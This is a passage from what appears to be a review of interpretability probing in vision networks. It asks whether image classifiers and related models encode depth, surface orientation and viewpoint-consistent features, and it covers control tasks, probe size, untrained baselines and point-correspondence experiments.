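A probe that outperforms all these controls may still detect something other than depth. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that a set of examples never fully determines a concept. Where people see an aeroplane, a network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Similarly, a probe trained on photographs of rooms may detect a direction for fine texture, which is only a cue to distance. Räz suggests synthetic datasets as a partial remedy. For depth, an experimenter could render a scene with fine texture on a near surface and coarse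 texture on a far one, then check whether the probe's estimate follows distance or texture.

### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang also wanted to know how much of a probe's score could come from memorising. They built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeping it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

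The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe gained 0.1 percentage points on the real task but could memorise almost all of the control task. Selectivity also distinguished trained from untrained layers when accuracy could not. The linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on the untrained one, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. The probe on the untrained layer had probably relied more on recognising individual words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, still presents selectivity as the way to interpret a high probe score.

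Photographs have no vocabulary, so an experimenter who probes for depth has to decide what the probe might be memorising. The obvious candidate is each patch's position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where an internal state's position in a chain of reasoning partly predicts the property being tested. One of its controls keeps the real labels but shuffles them among states at the same position. A depth experiment could similarly swap measurements between photographs, so that the top left patch of one receives the depth of the top left patch of another. Position predicts the shuffled depths as well as the real ones. If the probe's error is lower on the real depths, the difference comes from information in the activations about the particular photograph.

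Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks because selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. That assumption is doubtful for images too, because if the activations mark each patch's position clearly, even a linear probe can use its 768 weights to fit a random depth to each of the 196 positions. Its selectivity would then be low because position is easy to read from the activations, rather than because the probe is too powerful.

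### How large should the probe be?

Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe's accuracy depends on its own capacity to learn the task as well as on the representations it is trained on. Researchers disagree about how much capacity a probe should have.

Linear probes add almost no computation of their own, which is the argument for them in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), a study of language models and vision-language models. A linear probe takes one weighted sum, which is also the first thing each unit in the network's next layer does with its inputs. If a linear probe can read depth from a layer, the next layer could therefore use that information immediately. Larger probes scored higher in the same study, but their scores rose and fell across the layers in the same pattern.

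El Banani and colleagues reply that linear probes suit categories, because a classifier must make categories linearly separable for its last layer. They find it "unclear why we should require the encoding of 3D properties to be linear". A network might also spread information about depth over several layers. Their probe therefore takes features from several stages of the network and passes them through further convolutional layers. To estimate depth in the indoor scenes, it divides the range from 0 to 10 m into 256 bins, estimates a probability for each bin and averages the bins' depths, weighted by these probabilities.

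The pinhole equation gives their argument some force. It puts an object of real width S and image width s at depth

Z = fS/s

where the camera fixes f. Suppose one activation is proportional to S and another to s. Together they determine the depth of every object, but no weighted sum of them equals Z, so a linear probe would do badly. If the activations instead encode log S and log s, a linear probe for log Z would be exact, because log Z = log f + log S − log s. A linear probe's result can thus depend on whether the experimenter asks for depth in metres or for its logarithm.

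The same example shows the problem with large probes. If a network represented only the real and apparent sizes of objects, a large probe could divide one by the other to estimate depth, and the experimenter would wrongly credit the network with that estimate. A probe that also read neighbouring patches and several layers could do more of the computation itself. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) concludes that researchers should look for principled families of non-linear probes rather than ban them or allow any function. It proposes that a suitable family should give stable results when researchers rewrite the network's activations in different coordinates without changing what the network computes.

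Pimentel and colleagues disagree with the defenders of linear probes. They recommend the most accurate probe available, because any probe gives only a lower limit on the information in the activations, and the best probe gives the tightest limit. By their own argument, however, training can't raise this information above the amount already in the input. They acknowledge this and suggest that the field should define and measure how easy the information is to extract. One approach is to see how much data a probe needs. Hewitt and Liang describe earlier work by Zhang and Bowman, in which probes on trained and untrained language models did almost equally well until the researchers cut the probes' training data. Probes on the trained models then did clearly better. Another approach, from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), is to count the bits needed to transmit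 the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule takes more bits, even if it is equally accurate in the end.

When Sanghavi compared the two kinds of probe on depth, the best average error was 0.875 m for the linear probe and 0.92 m for a probe with a hidden layer and about 197,000 adjustable numbers. Sanghavi takes this as a sign that the depth information is mainly linear. But the larger probe can represent any rule that the linear one can, so its higher error must come from how it learned. Sanghavi thinks it overfitted. With 675 photographs to learn from, it may have missed non-linear information that it could have found with more.

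*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that linear probes can also mislead, because they can accurately recover many properties from a random network with enough units. In the paper's simulation, the inputs depended on two hidden numbers, and a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from a random network about 100 units wide. The researchers then tried to predict the activations from the two numbers. The numbers explained 99% of the variation in the activations of a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights, but only about 20% in the random network.

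This reverse test is too strict for deciding whether one can read depth from a classifier. A classifier's activations vary mostly with what is in the picture, so they might contain depth even if it accounts for little of the variation. Kutluozen and colleagues say that a low score rules out only their strong definition, in which the chosen properties dominate the activations. Another of their tests is more useful here. They train a probe on pictures in one visual style and test it on pictures in another. Similarly, one could train a depth probe on photographs of rooms and test it on views straight down onto a cluttered table, where the bottom of the picture is no nearer to the camera than the top.

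Their main result also makes the untrained control more important. The theory guarantees a good linear readout only for a large enough random network, and it doesn't establish whether 768 activations are enough for depth in photographs. They were not enough in Sanghavi's experiment, since the probe did worse on the untrained transformer than on the trained one. Without this comparison, an experimenter can't tell whether a linear probe succeeded because of training or because the network had many units.

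| | The probe beats the controls | The probe does no better than the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Training made depth, or something closely tied to it, available to a single weighted sum | Depth may be absent, or present in a form that a weighted sum can't read |
| Larger probe | Training made depth easier to work out, but the probe may have done part of the work | Absence is more likely, provided that the probe had enough data and trained well |

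### When a probe fails

A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences from language models more accurately than comparable linear probes, across several languages. An experimenter who used only linear probes would have underestimated what the models represented. A depth probe can also fail because the experimenter chose the wrong layer, used too few photographs or averaged depth over patches that straddle the edge of a table.

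A mediocre probe score can be misleading. El Banani and colleagues tested several networks, including MiDaS, a network trained specifically to estimate depth. Probes on its features did worse than probes on the best self-supervised networks (which learn from images without labels) and about as well as probes on classifiers. Yet MiDaS's own output layers produce depth maps from those features, so the features must contain the depth information. A classifier with a similar score might also represent depth better than its score suggests.

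An experimenter can make a null result more convincing by running the same probe, with the same photographs, on a network known to estimate depth. If the probe fails on that network too, the test is at fault. If it succeeds there, but at every layer both linear and larger probes do no better on the classifier than on an untrained network, the most likely explanation is that training didn't make depth any easier to read from the classifier's activations.

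## Can depth and surface orientation be read from a classifier's features?

Probes can recover depth from networks trained only on category labels. They do so more accurately from the one classifier with a published control than from an untrained network of the same design. Accuracy varies widely with the classifier and the probe, and the results for surface orientation are weaker.

El Banani and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 26 networks that included two kinds of classifier. These were DeiT III, a vision transformer they tested in base and large sizes, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Both had learned from labelled photographs in ImageNet-22k, an extended ImageNet with about 22,000 categories. The researchers compared them with networks that had learned without category labels. MAE learns to fill in the missing three quarters of a photograph's patches. CLIP learns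 to match photographs with captions. iBOT and its successor DINOv2 learn to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph and to fill in the features of missing patches.

The researchers trained the depth probes for rooms on 24,231 frames of NYU Depth V2. For single objects, they used NAVI, a collection of photographs of 36 objects in many settings, each aligned with an accurate 3D model of the object. The table gives the percentage of pixels that the probes got right. A depth estimate counts as right if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, so for a wall 3 m away, any estimate from 2.4 to 3.75 m counts. An estimated surface normal is right if it is within 11.25 degrees of the true one.

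| Network | Training signal | Depth, rooms | Depth, objects | Orientation, rooms | Orientation, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III, base | Category labels | 86.9 | 59.7 | 39.6 | 26.9 |
| DeiT III, large | Category labels | 89.6 | 64.9 | 55.7 | 32.9 |
| ConvNeXt, base | Category labels | 80.2 | 43.6 | 25.8 | 21.7 |
| iBOT, large | Images alone | 91.1 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 45.2 |
| DINOv2, base | Images alone | 93.4 | 68.8 | 62.0 | 47.6 |
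| MAE, base | Images alone | 67.9 | 36.3 | 44.6 | 30.3 |
| CLIP, base | Captions | 52.1 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 17.0 |

Depth estimates from DeiT III's features are fairly close in accuracy to those from DINOv2's and much more accurate than those from MAE's or CLIP's. For indoor scenes, the root-mean-square error (which weights large mistakes more heavily than a plain average) was 0.33 m for DINOv2, 0.42 m for the base DeiT III, 0.66 m for MAE and 0.95 m for CLIP.

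DINOv2's lead probably overstates what a network loses by learning from labels. Its developers trained it on 142 million images, selected partly for their resemblance to existing research collections, including NYU Depth V2. iBOT is a fairer comparison because the version in the table has the same architecture as the large DeiT III and learned from the same photographs without their labels. It scored 1.5 percentage points higher on indoor depth. At the base size, DeiT III scored higher, with 86.9% to iBOT's 85.0%. The training procedures still differed in other ways, as El Banani and colleagues acknowledge, but these results don't suggest that learning from labels leaves a network with much less depth information than learning from images alone.

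### How much a probe can get from the floor

Some of the probes on weaker networks seemed to rely on the rule that "floor pixels are close", and simple geometry shows how far that rule can go. Suppose someone holds a camera level at a height H above the floor. A point on the floor at depth Z then appears below the centre of the picture by

y = fH/Z, so Z = fH/y

If the camera height H is 1.2 m and the focal length f is 500 pixels, a floor pixel 200 rows below the image centre is 3 m away, and one 100 rows below the centre is 6 m away. The row alone determines the depth. In practice the rule is only approximate, because cameras tilt and furniture covers parts of the floor, but a probe given only each pixel's row can still produce a smooth ramp that looks like a plausible depth map of a room. An equivalent rule for orientation is that the surface at floor pixels faces up.

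The floor rule, that lower parts of an image are nearer, is less useful for photographs of single objects. A toy dinosaur, for example, may face any direction, and its lower half may be no nearer than its upper half. El Banani and colleagues found that the maps from CLIP's features looked blurry but roughly correct for rooms and were plainly wrong for objects. DeiT III scored 59.7% on object depth, against 25.0% for CLIP and 36.3% for MAE, so the floor rule can't explain its results.

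The object test has its own weakness, because the probes were trained and tested on the same 34 NAVI objects. The test photographs were different from the training ones, with other backgrounds and poses. Even so, a probe that could recognise the dinosaur and roughly which side of it was showing could reproduce the depths it had learned for that side, much as the view network in the mug example matches stored pictures. Testing the probes on objects left out of training would rule this out.

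### Why orientation is harder

The base DeiT III did much better than MAE on depth but worse on orientation. The orientation gap depends on how much error is allowed, and in rooms both networks score about 74% when errors of up to 30 degrees are accepted. The contrast between depth and orientation is sharper for ConvNeXt, which supported a reasonable depth estimate in rooms but scored 25.8% on orientation, the lowest of all 26 networks.

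A perfect depth map determines the orientation of every surface, but an imperfect one may reveal very little about it. For example, two points 5 cm apart on a flat wall that faces the camera from 3 m away might have estimated depths of 3.00 m and 3.05 m. The second estimate is off by less than 2%, so a score that allows errors of up to 25% counts it as correct. Yet the two estimates imply that the wall slopes at 45 degrees. Such a score mostly measures whether the features distinguish near regions from far ones, while orientation depends on how depth changes from one point to the next.

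Size also mattered more for orientation. El Banani and colleagues describe the benefit of larger networks as fairly marginal, which fits most of their results, but the large DeiT III scored 55.7% on orientation in rooms, against 39.6% for the base version. The better architecture depended on the training. The transformer did better than ConvNeXt among networks trained on labels, but worse among networks trained on captions from the same collection of web images, with 30.1% against 43.5%. Claims about what classifiers represent therefore need to specify the network's size, architecture and training.

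### One classifier, layer by layer

El Banani and colleagues report no untrained control, but Sanghavi provides one for a single classifier, the base-sized ViT from the previous section. This classifier learned from the labels of ImageNet-21k (another name for the same extended ImageNet). The table shows the linear depth probe's average error at some of the layers. Layer 0 is the input layer, before the patches exchange any information.

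| Layer | Trained network | Untrained network | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.127 m | 1.195 m | 6% |
| 4 | 0.887 m | 1.112 m | 20% |
| 5 | 0.875 m | 1.111 m | 21% |
| 6 | 0.878 m | 1.094 m | 20% |
| 8 | 0.875 m | 1.122 m | 22% |
| 12 | 0.992 m | 1.091 m | 9% |

The improvement in the middle layers is good evidence that training on labels made depth easier to read. In the trained network, the probe's error also fell by 25 cm from the input layer to layer 8, even though the probe could already use the learned position code and the patch's pixels at the input layer. In the untrained network the error fell by only 7 cm, which suggests that most of the gain came from what the trained layers had learned to do with the picture.

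Sanghavi puts the gain from training at 23%, comparing the best error of 0.875 m with an untrained error of about 1.07 m, but those numbers give (1.07 − 0.875)/1.07, or 18%. Comparing the two networks at layer 8 gives 22%. The discrepancy is small and doesn't affect the conclusion, though 18% is the better figure for comparing each network at its best layer.

The paper's central claim is that object edges are easiest to read at layer 5 and depth at layer 8. For edges, Sanghavi trained probes to detect which patches contain the edge of an object, using photographs on which people had drawn the outlines. Sanghavi interprets the result as a hierarchy, in which the network first finds local structure and then the layout of the scene, and compares it to the order of processing in the primate visual cortex. But the depth errors at layers 5 and 8 are the same to the nearest millimetre, and the error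 at layer 6 is only 3 mm larger. In the untrained network, the error varies by 3 cm across the listed layers after the input, so differences of a few millimetres can't establish which layer is best for reading depth. With the larger probes, edges are easiest to read at layers 6 and 7 and depth at layer 6, which doesn't support the claimed delay either.

The way the two scores change across layers is better evidence for the order. The edge probe is scored by average precision, which would be 1 if the probe ranked every edge patch above every non-edge patch. This score rose from 0.456 at the input to 0.817 at layer 3, which is 96% of the way to its peak of 0.833. By the same layer, the depth error had fallen only 20% of the way to its minimum. Most of the remaining improvement in depth came between layers 3 and 4. Edges seem to become readable before depth in this network, but perhaps only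 one layer earlier.

Both scores get worse at the last layer, and Sanghavi describes this as a collapse. For edges that is fair, because the probe scored 0.617 on the trained network and 0.593 on the untrained one. For depth it is too strong. The trained network's advantage shrank from 25 cm at layer 8 to 10 cm at layer 12, so the linear probe still found some learned depth information there. (The larger probe did worse on the trained network than on the untrained one at this layer, probably because it overfitted.)

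Sanghavi attributes the decline to the last layer specialising in categories and discarding spatial detail. Another possible explanation is the network's design. A standard ViT computes the label from one extra vector that passes through the layers along with the patch vectors, and Sanghavi did not probe that vector. The network does not use the patch vectors after the last layer, so training does not directly favour keeping depth in them or removing it. The decline is therefore weak evidence of what information the network has available when it computes a label.

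These results come from one network and one collection of indoor photographs. On the same collection, Sanghavi's best probe had a root-mean-square error of 1.22 m, almost three times the 0.42 m for the base DeiT III, although the two networks have nearly the same architecture. For DeiT III, El Banani and colleagues used far more training photographs and a probe that combined three stages of the network and neighbouring patches. The classifier's features may contain much more depth information than a single weighted sum can extract, or the larger probe may have computed much of the depth itself. Testing the same large probe on an untrained DeiT III would help distinguish between these explanations.

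### An untrained network can find its way around a room

An experiment with a virtual room in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* (Luo, Mok and Love, 2024) shows how misleading decoding can be without an untrained network for comparison. Researchers who record from the hippocampus and nearby brain areas have found cells that become active when an animal is in a particular place, faces a particular direction or stands near a wall. Many regard these place cells, head-direction cells and border cells as the basis of an internal map. Luo and colleagues wanted to challenge this view, so they tested whether units of the same kinds would appear in networks that have nothing to do with navigation.

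The researchers built a virtual laboratory and rendered what an agent would see from 289 locations on the floor, facing 24 directions at each. They passed each picture separately through networks trained to recognise objects, including a ViT and the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Linear probes then estimated the agent's coordinates, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall. They trained the probes on some locations and tested them on others.

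The probes did far better than guessing at random or always guessing the centre, even when they had learned from only 30% of the locations. This was also true when the networks were untrained. Training VGG-16 improved the results somewhat, but the probes could estimate all these quantities accurately from an untrained ViT's features.

The likely reason is that the probes only had to learn one room. If the 289 locations form a 17 by 17 grid and the researchers chose 30% of them at random for training, about 94% of the test locations away from the walls have at least one training location among their eight neighbours. Neighbouring locations have similar views. If a network turns similar pictures into similar activations, as random networks usually do, a probe can interpolate between known views even if the network doesn't represent how far away anything is. Training a probe in one room and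 testing it in another, with different furniture, would be a much harder test of spatial knowledge and closer to the depth experiments with NYU Depth V2.

Luo and colleagues also found many units that met the usual criteria for place, head-direction and border cells, often for more than one type. When they removed the units that best fitted a criterion and trained new probes on the rest, the estimates hardly got worse. Removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Accuracy dropped markedly only when they removed the units to which the original probes had given the largest weights, and these weights had no clear relation to how well a unit fitted the criteria.

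For depth, this means that a unit that responds to nearby surfaces would be weak evidence that the network's depth information is located in that unit, because the other units might support an equally good estimate. This also helps explain why the depth studies probe whole layers. The paper's broader argument about the brain is more doubtful. A probe can work without the place-like units in an object-recognition network, but a rat may still need its place cells, because its brain may use them in ways that a newly trained probe does not.

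### What boxes add to labels

Detection transformers are closely related to image classifiers, but they learn to find objects as well as name them. Given a photograph, a detection transformer produces a vector for each object it finds, and its last layers use that vector to compute the object's category and a rectangle around it. Kim, Samplawski and Marlin (2026) tested five of these networks in *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers*. The networks' training data included categories and rectangles but no depths.

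Predicting rectangles around objects brings a network much closer to estimating depth than predicting labels does. An object's depth is Z = fS/s, where f is the camera's focal length, S is the object's real width and s is its width in the image. The category suggests S, since most cars are about 1.8 m wide, and the rectangle gives s. A detection transformer has to produce both the category and the rectangle, so it must represent the two main inputs to a depth estimate, while a classifier has to produce only the category. Success with a detection transformer therefore can't show what labels alone would teach a network.

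Kim and colleagues first probed for the depth at the centre of each rectangle. For cars in Virtual KITTI 2, a set of computer-generated street scenes, a linear probe on DETR, the original detection transformer, had an average error of 1.01 m, or 8.3% of the true depth. A small non-linear probe reduced the error to 0.54 m, or 3.6%. For objects of many kinds in the indoor scenes of NYU Depth V2, the linear probe's error was 0.58 m (about 24%) and the non-linear probe's was 0.51 m (about 20%). The percentages are higher indoors because the objects are closer to the camera.

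The study has no untrained network, but it does include an informative control, a probe that received only the four numbers describing the rectangle.

| Probe input | Cars, linear | Cars, non-linear | Indoor objects, linear | Indoor objects, non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle only | 4.27 m | 1.02 m | 0.87 m | 0.77 m |
| DETR's object vector | 1.01 m | 0.54 m | 0.58 m | 0.51 m |

The linear probe on the rectangle did badly on cars because, in the formula, Z depends on 1/s, which no weighted sum of the rectangle's measurements can compute. The non-linear probe did well with the rectangle alone because cars vary little in size. DETR's vector still halved the non-linear probe's error. Category can't explain this, since every object in the test was a car. The vector may encode which way the car is facing. A car's rectangle is much wider from the side than from behind, so a probe that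 can't tell the two views apart will misjudge the distance.

Indoors, category may explain more of the improvement. A rectangle of a given size could contain a cup on a desk or a sofa across the room, and the vector distinguishes them. Kim and colleagues suggest that typical depths for each category contribute. They don't report a probe that received both the rectangle and the category scores, which would have measured this contribution.

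They also probed for the position of cars and other road users in real street photographs from the KITTI collection, where the median distance was 25.3 m. They report an average error of 0.50 m for DETR, compared with 0.30 m for MonoDETR, a network designed and trained to locate objects in 3D. These figures are averages over three axes. DETR's errors were 0.33 m sideways, 0.12 m vertically and 1.03 m in depth, which average 0.49 m. Its estimated position was therefore at least 1.03 m from the true one on average, which is about twice the reported error but still accurate for an object 25 m away.

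Depth Anything 2, a network built to estimate depth, had lower error than any of the five detection transformers once Kim and colleagues gave it a small trainable output network. Its error was then 0.50 m on the cars and 0.36 m indoors. Without that addition, its average errors on both collections were higher than those of all five transformers with non-linear probes. But the transformers had an advantage in that comparison, because the researchers had trained the probes on the same collections they used for testing and had not adapted Depth Anything 2 to either.

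### Newer comparisons

More recent work has repeated the single-image tests mainly on networks that learn without labels. *MuM* (2025) introduces a network that learns to fill in missing patches using several views of the same scene. The paper uses El Banani and colleagues' protocol for surface normals, and its network does better than MAE but worse than DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on both depth and normals. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) probes DINOv2, MAE and iBOT layer by layer, but again includes no network trained on labels.

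Authors also describe similar results in very different terms. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) says that frozen features already encode the geometry that vision-language models fail to put into words. *Splat and Distill* (2026) says that networks like DINOv2 have a limited ability to support depth and surface normal estimation, and tries to improve it with 3D reconstructions. Both can be right, because the features can contain enough geometry for a useful estimate and still much less than a network could learn from 3D data.

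McDougall expected networks trained on video to do better on shape, and there is some relevant evidence for depth. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) used the same kind of probe on several networks and measured their depth errors on a set of filmed scenes. The error was 0.323 for WAN2.1-14B, a large network that generates video, and 0.534 for DINOv2. But V-JEPA, which also learned from video, did worse than DINOv2, with an error of 0.613. The order stayed the same with a smaller probe. Learning from video may help, but it doesn't guarantee better depth information than a good network can get from still images.

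*PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) tested 31 trained networks from ten families, including the classifiers DeiT III and the original ViT. To find out whether pictures of an object in similar poses have similar features, the researchers rendered 162 views of each of 125 objects. They then ranked these views by how similar their patch features were to those of another view or a real photograph. All ten families showed some sensitivity to pose, though the degree varied widely. With rendered pictures, the signal was always strongest at an intermediate layer, which agrees with the depth errors in Sanghavi's classifier. The test used no probe, so the result can't come from a probe's own computation. But turning an object by ten degrees also changes its two-dimensional image only slightly, so the sensitivity to pose may partly be sensitivity to how similar the images are.

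### From reading depth to a map of surfaces

These results support the readout claim, the lowest rung of the ladder. The evidence is clearest for the ViT that Sanghavi tested, because even a linear probe did better on the trained network than on the untrained one. The results for DeiT III suggest that other classifiers contain at least as much depth information, including differences in depth within a single object. If McDougall meant that a classifier's activity contains no information about 3D space beyond what an untrained network would pass on, he was wrong about at least one classifier.

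It is unclear what information the probes use. None of these studies compared probes of a classifier's features with a model given only each pixel's position and the category of the object there. If such a model did as well as the probes, the depth information in a classifier might consist only of what objects are present and where they usually are.

The next rung requires a surface map like Marr's 2½-D sketch, in which depth and orientation describe the same surfaces. The large DeiT III comes closest among the classifiers, but a probe on its features predicted orientation to within 11.25 degrees for just over half of the pixels in rooms and a third of those on objects. El Banani and colleagues also trained separate probes for depth and orientation, so even two accurate maps might be inconsistent with each other. Networks that were good at one task were usually good at the other, but this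 did not hold for individual images. For DINOv2 in rooms, the correlation between depth and orientation errors was 0.37 across images and only 0.13 across pixels. The researchers attribute this to the two tasks relying on different visual cues.

A more direct test for a unified map of the visible surfaces would compare the slope of the estimated depth map at each point with the separately estimated surface normal. If the two agreed on unfamiliar scenes, including where both were wrong, that would suggest that the features describe a single set of surfaces. Until someone runs this test on a classifier, the evidence supports only rough depth and some information about orientation.

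## Do the features hold together when the viewpoint changes?

A classifier's activations could support a good depth estimate for every photograph and still be unrelated across two photographs of the same mug. Viewpoint consistency, the third of the four claims about 3D space, means that the activations for a point in the scene either stay similar when the camera moves or change predictably. The most common experiment tests only whether they stay similar.

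### Matching points across two photographs

A correspondence test uses two photographs of the same object. An experimenter passes each through the network separately and picks a point in the first, such as the tip of a toy dinosaur's tail. The network's activations at that point form a vector. The experimenter then finds the most similar vector from the second photograph and checks whether it also corresponds to the tip of the tail. Like *PoseBench*, the test needs no probe.

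El Banani and colleagues measured similarity by cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors a and b and ignores their lengths:

D(a, b) = 1 − a·b / (|a||b|)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tail tip has the vector (3, 1) in the first photograph and (6, 2.5) in the second, where a foot has the vector (1, 3). The distance is 0.0027 to the tail tip and 0.4 to the foot, so the match is correct. Other points have several almost equally good matches. The researchers therefore ranked the matches by

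r = 1 − D₀/D₁

where D₀ is the distance to the best match and D₁ the distance to the second best, and kept the top 1,000. If the foot is the second-best match for the tail tip, r is 0.99. If another location had a distance of 0.004, r would be only about 0.33.

For single objects, the researchers used pairs of NAVI photographs that show the same object in different surroundings, turned by up to 120 degrees. A match counted as correct if the two points were within a set distance of each other on the object. They tested features from four depths in each network, and the table gives the highest percentage of correct matches among the four. Among the networks in the table, Stable Diffusion generates pictures from text, and SAM outlines objects without naming them.

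| Network | Training signal | 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III, base | Category labels | 91.5 | 62.8 | 37.9 | 26.7 |
| DeiT III, large | Category labels | 92.3 | 65.5 | 39.2 | 27.4 |
| ConvNeXt, base | Category labels | 80.3 | 52.2 | 31.5 | 20.3 |
| iBOT, large | Images alone | 93.1 | 66.2 | 39.0 | 27.0 |
| DINOv2, base | Images alone | 94.4 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 32.0 |
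| MAE, base | Images alone | 76.9 | 43.1 | 20.3 | 11.1 |
| CLIP, base | Captions | 42.3 | 26.2 | 16.2 | 10.7 |
| Stable Diffusion | Generating images from text | 91.2 | 58.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| SAM, base | Object outlines | 88.6 | 56.5 | 25.3 | 12.9 |

Every network did worse as the turn increased, but some declined much faster than others. DeiT III and Stable Diffusion were about equally accurate for turns of less than 30 degrees, but beyond 90 degrees DeiT III was right more than twice as often. Learning from labels doesn't seem to have lowered accuracy. The large DeiT III did as well on the widest turns as the large iBOT, which learned from the same photographs without labels. At the base size, DeiT III was more accurate, at 26.7% to iBOT's 20.8%.

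The base DeiT III matched points best after layer 6 for turns of up to 60 degrees and after layer 9 for wider ones, possibly because later features depend more on which part of the object is present and less on how that part looks from one side. By the twelfth and last layer, the score fell to 62.7% for the smallest turns and 16.7% for the largest. Sanghavi found a similar decline in the late layers in how well a probe could predict depth.

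Matching points between views was harder in rooms. On 1,500 pairs of photographs from ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans, the base DeiT III matched 38.3% of points correctly when the camera had turned by less than 15 degrees between photographs, and 7.2% when it had turned by more than 60. MiDaS, which was trained on measured depths, did best on the widest turns but matched only 14.3% correctly.

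El Banani and colleagues conclude that the networks learn representations that are "view-consistent, not 3D consistent". Part of the decline for objects, however, is probably due to surfaces that only one of the photographs shows. When a distant cylinder turns about its own axis by an angle θ, the share of its first image that remains visible in the second is

(1 + cos θ)/2

This is 98% for a turn of 15 degrees, 63% for 75 degrees and 37% for 105 degrees. The researchers did not exclude points that the second photograph doesn't show. Ranking by r may remove many of them, so scores at 105 degrees could exceed 37%, but even perfectly consistent features might score well below 100% on the widest turns. Hidden surfaces can't explain the whole decline, because they affect every network, yet Stable Diffusion's score fell much further than DeiT III's. Stable Diffusion and SAM also did very badly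 on photographs of an eagle that had turned only in the plane of the picture, which hides none of its surface.

### Which leg of the chair?

The mistakes suggest what some features encode instead of a position on the solid object. El Banani and colleagues used SPair-71k, a collection of photographs in which people have marked corresponding parts of different objects of the same kind, such as the four legs of two chairs. For each marked part in one photograph, they found the best match in the other and recorded which marked part was nearest to that match.

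Stable Diffusion's features gave accurate matches when the two chairs faced roughly the same way. When the viewpoints differed a lot, the features matched legs to the wrong legs and seat corners to the wrong corners, but rarely legs to corners. The researchers suggest that the features combine the kind of part with its place in the picture, as in "the chair leg on the right", which is a different leg when the chair is seen from behind.

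Stable Diffusion's features confused an aeroplane's two horizontal tail surfaces, which look alike, when the viewpoint changed a lot. The features still matched the vertical fin accurately, which looks similar but stands upright, so the large change in viewpoint was not enough by itself to cause the mistakes. The researchers suspect a link with a known fault in 3D models made with image generators, where an animal sometimes has several faces.

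They did not run this analysis on a classifier, but DeiT III's overall scores on SPair-71k depended much less on viewpoint than Stable Diffusion's. With features from after layer 9, the base version of DeiT III matched 37.7% of parts correctly when the viewpoints were similar and 35.4% when they were very different. Stable Diffusion's best score started higher, at 58.0%, but fell to 28.5%. This doesn't establish that DeiT III's features are consistent in 3D, because matching by features that encoded only "chair leg" would find the right leg about a quarter of the time from any viewpoint.

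### Similar activations or predictable ones

El Banani and colleagues offer two explanations for why features that are good for estimating depth are poor for matching across views. The networks may have learned separate representations for different views, perhaps linked as in Koenderink and van Doorn's account of human vision. Or they may just be good "image models", whose features distinguish the contents of a picture well enough to estimate depth and orientation without relating one view to another.

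The correspondence test can't decide between these, because it looks only for similar activations and ignores predictable differences. Imagine a network whose activations encode exactly where each point on a cylinder lies relative to the camera. If α is the point's position around the cylinder and θ is the camera's, both in degrees, let the activations be

h = (cos(α − θ), sin(α − θ))

When the camera is at 0 degrees, the activations for the point at 50 degrees encode an angle of 50 degrees. When the camera moves to 40 degrees, the activations for the same point encode an angle of 10 degrees. The best match for the original activations is now the point at 90 degrees, which appears where the first point used to be in the picture. Every match is wrong by 40 degrees, although the activations specify the geometry perfectly. Rotating all the activations by 40 degrees would correct every match.

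An accurate 2½-D sketch could fail the correspondence test in the same way, because it also depends on the viewer's position. To detect this kind of consistency, an experimenter has to train a readout that compares two views.

### Mental rotation

Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, trained such a readout on a version of Shepard and Metzler's experiment. Each problem consisted of two pictures from different viewpoints. The second picture showed the same object or scene as the first in half of the problems, and its mirror image in the other half. Telling these cases apart requires more than recognising the parts, because a shape and its mirror image have the same parts.

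The researchers made seven sets of 20,000 problems. Two sets used figures built from five to nine cubes. In the easier set, the camera moved around the figure at a constant elevation, while in the harder one, called Free, the elevation changed too. Three sets used strings of letters or invented symbols. The last two showed three to six pieces of fruit on a table, photographed by a virtual camera from different sides.

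For each layer of a network, Mason and colleagues averaged the patch vectors of each picture in a pair into one vector. A small trainable network then turned each of the two vectors into 128 numbers, took the absolute differences between the two lists, and used them to estimate the probability that the pictures showed the same object rather than its mirror image. Guessing would be right half the time.

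They compared base, large and huge versions of CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and Google's ViT. ViT learned from the labels of ImageNet-21k, as did the network that Sanghavi probed. Each network beat chance at one or more layers on the easier cube figures, but ViT generally did worse than the others. Its base and large versions did best in the early layers, whereas most of the others peaked in the middle. Accuracy usually declined towards the last layer. On the Free figures, only the huge DINOv3 had any success, and only around layer 18.

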